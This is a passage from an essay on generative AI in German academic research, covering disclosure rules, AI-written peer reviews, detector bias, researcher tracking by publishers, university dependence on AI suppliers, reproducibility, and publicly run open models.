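She is the sole author, and the disclosure is roughly what the DFG asks for. But Frisch and colleagues allow researchers to use AI to find literature only if they read, classify and analyse it themselves. She therefore has to read the 40 studies, which takes up most of the time she hoped to save. TU Darmstadt's recommendations also require her to check every factual statement by conventional means and give it a citable source. They would let her omit the label if the output had only given her ideas and her own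 thinking clearly predominated, but a polished draft does not meet that condition. Uploading the studies to the chatbot would raise another copyright question, about using other people's material in prompts, which Rack (2025) lists separately from training in *KI und wissenschaftliches Publizieren*.

Gehring's story implies that the review is usable once the researcher has laboriously checked it. If she has only confirmed that the 40 titles exist, she can't answer for the review's claims about them, and the reader's trust is misplaced. Gehring's view matches the rules on this point.

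They differ over the three schools. The model may have taken that division from an overview article in its training data that is not among the 40 studies. In that case, the researcher presents another scholar's idea as her own without knowing it. German rules generally treat plagiarism as misconduct only if it is intentional or grossly negligent, so a careful researcher would probably be cleared, but the other scholar would still get no credit. Rules that hold someone responsible cannot repair this loss, and Gehring and George's objection to undisclosed sources is strongest here. The best protection is for the researcher to look for earlier versions of the division herself, as she should if a colleague had suggested it.

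Another weakness of her disclosure is that readers can't learn from it how many of the 40 studies she has read, which is what they most need to know. Journals could ask authors to confirm that they have read every work they cite. Editors could rarely check this, but an author who confirmed it falsely would be lying, whereas today an author who hasn't read the studies can honestly disclose her use of AI.

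### AI text in journals and peer review

The same software helps non-native English speakers, whom scholarly publishing has long treated badly. In *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, Amano and colleagues (2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists from eight countries. Non-native speakers early in their careers needed about 50% more time to write a paper in English, and non-native speakers were about two and a half times as likely to report a rejection because of their language. A model that corrects a paper's English leaves its findings and references alone. Rödel, in *Zwischen Effizienz und Integrität*, also sees efficiency gains when researchers use AI to write and structure their manuscripts, along with open questions about authorship, integrity and quality. Gehring's powder metaphor covers both people who use AI to improve their grammar and people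 who take an argument from it, but the rules should distinguish between them because only the second group puts readers' trust at risk.

Researchers have taken up generative AI quickly. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched more than 15 million abstracts for words, such as "delves", whose use rose sharply after ChatGPT's release. They concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts from 2024. The method doesn't distinguish abstracts that a model corrected from those it wrote, so the figure indicates how common the tools are but not how many authors have let them replace their own thinking.

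The figures for peer review are more troubling. The detection company Pangram estimated in November 2025 that AI had written 21 per cent of the roughly 76,000 reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in their entirety. Pangram has a commercial interest in such findings. Machine-learning researchers are also unusually fond of AI, so the share may be lower in other disciplines. But a review is valuable only as an expert's judgement, and an author who receives a generated review does not get that judgement. Generating a review may also breach confidentiality, which is why the DFG told its reviewers in 2023 not to use generative models on grant proposals. According to PH Weingarten's comparison, Elsevier also forbids AI in peer review.

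Such bans are hard to enforce. According to *The Authorship Conundrum Caused by GenAI Output* (2026), a research paper from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, it is now practically impossible to tell whether a human or an AI created a piece of content. Detectors can also cast suspicion on honest authors. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese speakers and found that, on average, they wrongly flagged 61 per cent of the essays. Some newer detectors make far fewer such mistakes, but even an error rate of 1 per cent would put ten of every thousand honest submissions under suspicion. In Gehring's story, people label and check the origin of every text. If real journals did this, honest authors would do the labelling, and second-language writers might bear most of the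 suspicion.

Science Media Center Germany's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), an October announcement of a press briefing, described journals with more and more submissions and too few reviewers. It also said that AI helps paper mills, businesses that sell fake data or whole studies to researchers. This supports Gehring's fear of a flood of text for which nobody can answer. But paper mills were in business long before ChatGPT, and their customers put their names to studies they hadn't written because universities and funders reward long publication lists. They would still have that incentive without chatbots.

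## Commercial suppliers and the duties of universities and funders

Gehring was criticising commercial suppliers before ChatGPT appeared, starting with academic publishers. In *Wissenschaftlertracking*, an article in the magazine *Forschung & Lehre*, Gehring (2021) argued that the large publishers still sold access to articles but now also collected and sold data about the researchers who used their services. By her account, about 70 tracking tools ran while a researcher read a *Nature* article, recording the reader's identity, clicks and typing speed. Gehring was responding to *Datentracking in der Wissenschaft* (2021), an information paper by the DFG's library committee. She welcomed its warning but thought that the committee's call for legislation distracted from the awkward question of why the libraries, the DFG and the negotiators of DEAL, Germany's national contracts with the biggest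 publishers, had failed to protect readers.

She went into more detail in a report for *Open Access*, a volume edited by Schimank (2023), much of it about her own working life. Publishers send her the contract together with the proofs, and she can only click to accept it. Her university's library offered a course on open-access publishing "with Springer Nature", which she considered advertising presented as teaching. Some university managements buy analyses of research performance from the publishers that track their staff, so in her view taxpayers pay for one service a third time. She writes that she uses the commercial translation program DeepL, and she is not opposed to software, though a vice-president of her university once invited her to lunch because he suspected that she was.

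The problem has persisted through several rounds of contracts. Fadeeva (2026), in *Science Tracking über Transformationsverträge und Wissenschaftsplattformen*, still describes systematic surveillance of researchers by the former large publishers, and her subtitle suggests that the data, once bycatch, are now the main target.

### What Gehring asks of institutions

Gehring directs most of her demands at the people who sign contracts with suppliers. She wants negotiators to rule out tracking, and researchers and their associations to take part in the negotiations. She argues that public research institutions should refuse services that track their users, even if each user has clicked to accept terms that break EU data protection law. She thinks strict contracts with penalties could stop the tracking, but that institutions avoid such contracts because they would start a power struggle. The head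 of administration at her university gave her the more mundane explanation that managements have to take any chance to cut costs and can't also handle worries about the whole system.

Gehring opposes letting ministries take over publishing. The sociologist Tilman Reitz, who wrote the other report in Schimank's volume, thinks the science system could publish standard papers itself, with a separate segment for the humanities and social sciences. Gehring objects that the state would then both steer research and control its output. She proposes a public infrastructure for digital publishing that researchers, parliaments, public media and private authors could use. Commercial publishers could use it too, as long as they act as publishers and not as data brokers.

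Neither text discusses how universities should buy chatbots or cloud storage. At a workshop in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, Gehring mentioned AI only in passing, saying that open-access licences let AI systems worldwide use scholars' texts. Her demands would apply fairly easily to a contract with an AI company, but this is an inference from what she wrote about publishers.

"Digital sovereignty" is roughly the ability to use digital technology on one's own terms. In 2021 Gehring used the phrase for the duty to refuse services that track people. Augsberg and Gehring (2022) were more cautious about the related term "data sovereignty". In the title of their introduction to a book on data sovereignty, they asked whether the term's ambiguity was an opportunity. University managers now apply the idea of digital sovereignty to AI. Reckzeh-Stein (2025) writes in *Digitale Souveränität*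 that it is becoming more important because generative AI raises questions about control over data, the transparency of models and dependence on a few global suppliers.

### How a university becomes dependent

In *KI und kein Zurück*, a set of slides from Tübingen, Bahr distinguishes dependence through contracts, competition, habit and the supplier's own power. In practice, these forms of dependence tend to build on one another.

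Suppose a university buys a chatbot licence for 5,000 employees. The contract binds them all, although few had a say in it. They enter manuscripts, interview transcripts and exam questions into the service, and save prompts and assistants there. After a year, lecturers have made the product part of their courses and the administration has reorganised its work around it. The computing centre has stopped developing its own tool because it could not keep up. Then the supplier raises the price, changes the terms or replaces the model.

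By now, switching to another supplier would be expensive. If each employee needs four hours to move material and learn another product, the switch takes 20,000 hours, which costs about a million euros at 50 euros an hour. The current supplier can raise its bill by almost that much before switching becomes cheaper.

Publishers have a stronger hold on researchers than chatbot suppliers do. Schimank explains that publishers could raise prices ruthlessly because researchers need particular journals as people need air. Chatbots are easier to replace, and competition has pushed prices down. OpenAI charged developers $30 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $2.50 for its successor GPT-4o in late 2024. The greater danger is probably an office package that combines email, files and AI, because a university can't replace the AI without disrupting the rest.

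Universities could learn from DEAL when negotiating AI licences, despite Gehring's objections to it. Gerard Meijer, one of its negotiators, recalls in the same volume that publishers used to make libraries keep prices secret and played the libraries off against one another. The DEAL contracts are public and national. Universities that negotiate one by one would give up that advantage.

### Confidentiality and repeatability

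Prompts reveal more than clicks because a publisher's tracking data show what a historian reads, whereas a chatbot may receive her unpublished argument. Gehring made the related point in 2022 that humanities texts are especially vulnerable in a digital environment where others can observe and copy them, because the texts contain the whole scholarly achievement. Researchers also handle other people's confidential material, such as patient data or a colleague's manuscript under review.

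A university contract can protect these secrets better than no contract. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep users' chats, including deleted ones, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts but exempted the versions for companies and universities. A university that refuses to buy any AI service may therefore drive its staff to private accounts with weaker protection. But even a contract may not keep data from US authorities. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that data held in France would never reach them without French consent.

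The threat to repeatability is more specific to AI. Researchers often can't rerun an analysis on a commercial model years later, whereas they can still read an old journal article. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would switch off Codex, a programming model used in about a hundred research papers. It kept access open for researchers only after protests. Models can also change under the same name. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked GPT-4 in March and June 2023 whether given numbers were prime. Its accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent, about the same as guessing. Companies now let customers select dated versions of a model, but still decide when to withdraw them.

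The withdrawal of a model matters little if a researcher used it only to correct her English. But if it sorted 2,000 interview answers into categories, it is part of the method, and nobody can check that step once the model is gone. She can avoid this problem by using an open model, whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers learned in training) for download. She can then keep a copy and run it again, and differences in hardware will change the results only slightly, if at all.

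### What the RfII recommended under her chairmanship

The RfII has mostly dealt with the data and infrastructure behind such research. The following positions are the council's, though Gehring quotes some of them with approval. In 2021 the council opposed requiring researchers to hand over data for commercial use early in a project, because this would disturb the free exchange of information among colleagues. It accepted commercial use as long as other researchers could continue to work with the data and the public could benefit from them.

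The RfII's later papers are more about organisation. *Enhancing data sharing and (re-)use in German and European research* (2024) recommends how to develop and coordinate data infrastructures that several institutions run together. Netzwerk Universitätsmedizin lists lasting funding, reliable responsibilities and better interaction between AI, high-performance computing and research software as points in the position paper of July 2025. The council saw a particular need to secure the long-term operation of shared data infrastructures.

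In its early 2026 comments on the draft research data law, the RfII supported easier access to public data for economists and social scientists but found the law's name misleading, because the draft did not cover all research or all kinds of research data.

Lasting funding may do more than a ban on tracking to reduce dependence on commercial suppliers. Gehring wrote in 2021 that libraries had helped the publishers' services to spread partly because they could not build their own as well or as fast. A computing centre funded through a series of three-year projects will have the same problem with AI.

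### Two institutional answers

The 2026 recommendations of the Science Council (Wissenschaftsrat) on higher education in times of generative AI are mainly about learning. Folkmar Bornemann, a mathematician at the Technical University of Munich, led the working group that prepared them. He discusses their central idea, "intellectual sovereignty", in the council's podcast episode *KI kann nicht für uns lernen* of 27 November 2026. The council fears that students who hand tasks to AI will lose critical judgement or never develop it. It wants teaching to concentrate more on the laborious process of learning and less on the finished product. It also wants universities to set up AI-free spaces as protected places to practise a discipline's methods and debate, but does not intend these as a general ban. Bornemann says he would never leave his own understanding to an AI and doesn't want to lose his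 style, which he compares to Bauhaus design.

To reduce dependence, the council recommends that universities and federal states share expensive computing infrastructure and central legal advice. This fits Gehring's complaint that institutions sign contracts they do not fully understand, but there is no evidence that she helped write the recommendations. She has also disagreed sharply with the council before. In her 2023 report, she criticized its paper on open access for what she called the outlandish idea of treating a philosopher's choice of publisher as misconduct.

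The library of the Technical University of Darmstadt has written a more practical document. Its recommendations (Universitäts- und Landesbibliothek Darmstadt 2025, version of 22 September 2025) distinguish uses of AI as follows.

| Use of AI | Label or documentation? |
|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar, structuring a text, collecting ideas | No |
| Searching for literature or search terms | No |
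| Summarising or translating a text | No, if the author has checked the result |
| Rephrasing, generating text, drafting an outline, finding arguments | Depends on the extent |
| Transcribing recordings, producing images | Yes |

Departments and examiners set the binding rules, which can be stricter, and they may treat an unlabelled passage in an exam paper as attempted deception. Some of the library's distinctions are unconvincing. A transcript needs a label but a checked summary does not, even though a summary is more likely to distort somebody's argument. The library's sample table also lists a checked DeepL translation, which its own rules would not require anyone to declare.

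The library is stricter about prompts. It says authors should document them when the output enters the argument, method or analysis, when AI is the object of the research, or when others must be able to repeat the work. It also suggests treating long exchanges as research data. These records help readers see what an author did, but they don't let readers repeat it, since the library notes that AI output is generally not reproducible.

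The section on saving conversations covers only ChatGPT, and one of its methods relies on a public link to a page on OpenAI's servers. If the company deletes the page, that evidence is lost. The library reduces this risk by recommending an additional copy in a simple table format. Still, a public library is teaching people to use one company's product, much as in the Springer Nature course that annoyed Gehring. The library's rules are more useful to a student about to submit a thesis, but the Science Council's proposal would do more about commercial suppliers.

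### Models run by universities and public bodies

Germany already has alternatives to commercial chatbots. Since 2024 the GWDG, the computing centre of the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society, has offered Chat AI to researchers and students. The service runs open models on the GWDG's own machines and keeps chat histories in the user's browser. It also offers OpenAI models, but requests to those go to outside servers, so users have to check which model they select. The GWDG's head, Ramin Yahyapour, was Gehring's podcast guest on universities and the large IT companies. The research centre in Jülich runs a similar service called Blablador.

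Such services are affordable but not much cheaper than commercial ones. In 2025 a server that could hold one of the largest open models cost roughly 300,000 euros. Spread over four years, that comes to nearly 100,000 euros a year, including about 22,000 euros for electricity. A university with 25,000 students might need three servers and two administrators at 85,000 euros each, or about 18 euros per student per year. California State University agreed in 2025 to pay OpenAI about 17 million dollars over 18 months for more than 500,000 students and staff, or about 22 dollars per person per year. A small university would pay far more per person for its own service because it also needs administrators. This is a good argument for the Science Council's shared infrastructure.

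Training a model costs much more than running one. The German project OpenGPT-X received about 14 million euros of public money. In November 2024 it released Teuken-7B, which is about a sixtieth the size of Llama 3.1, one of the largest open models at the time. European money may help, and the Europäische Kommission's *Eine europäische Strategie für künstliche Intelligenz in der Wissenschaft* (2025) prepares RAISE, a shared European resource for AI in science.

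Open models used to be much worse than commercial ones. The research group Epoch AI put the gap at about a year in late 2024 and about three months in October 2025. In late 2026 the best open models, most of them Chinese, are still some months behind. This lag hardly matters for correcting English or transcribing interviews, but it matters more for long research tasks, where small differences in reliability add up over many steps. The gap can be wider in practice, because a computing centre serving thousands of users may only be able to afford smaller models.

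In its September 2026 position paper, *Für Digitale Souveränität im Bereich Künstlicher Intelligenz*, DINI, a German association for information infrastructure, commits itself to freedom and openness in research and teaching. In the Weizenbaum-Institut's *KI-Innovation beruht auf Commons, nicht Big Tech*, Sebastian Koth argues for decentralised AI infrastructure that serves the common good, and says that science already shows how to build it.

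But running a model in Göttingen does not change how its developer trained it. Most companies that release open models keep their training data secret, so Gehring and George's complaint about undisclosed sources applies to these models too. Apertus, released in September 2025 by two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, is a rare exception. Its developers documented the training data and excluded websites that had opted out, but the model is much less capable than the best commercial ones.

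Gehring's warning about state publishing is also relevant to public AI, though she did not apply it there. She wrote that even well-meant "fine-tuning" in favour of peace, democracy or minorities could do terrible damage in the humanities. She meant political influence on texts, but developers use the same word for the later training that shapes a model's answers. If a ministry ordered a single national model for all universities, it would have to decide how that model answers questions about war or gender. A service like Chat AI, which offers models from several developers, at least lets scholars compare answers.
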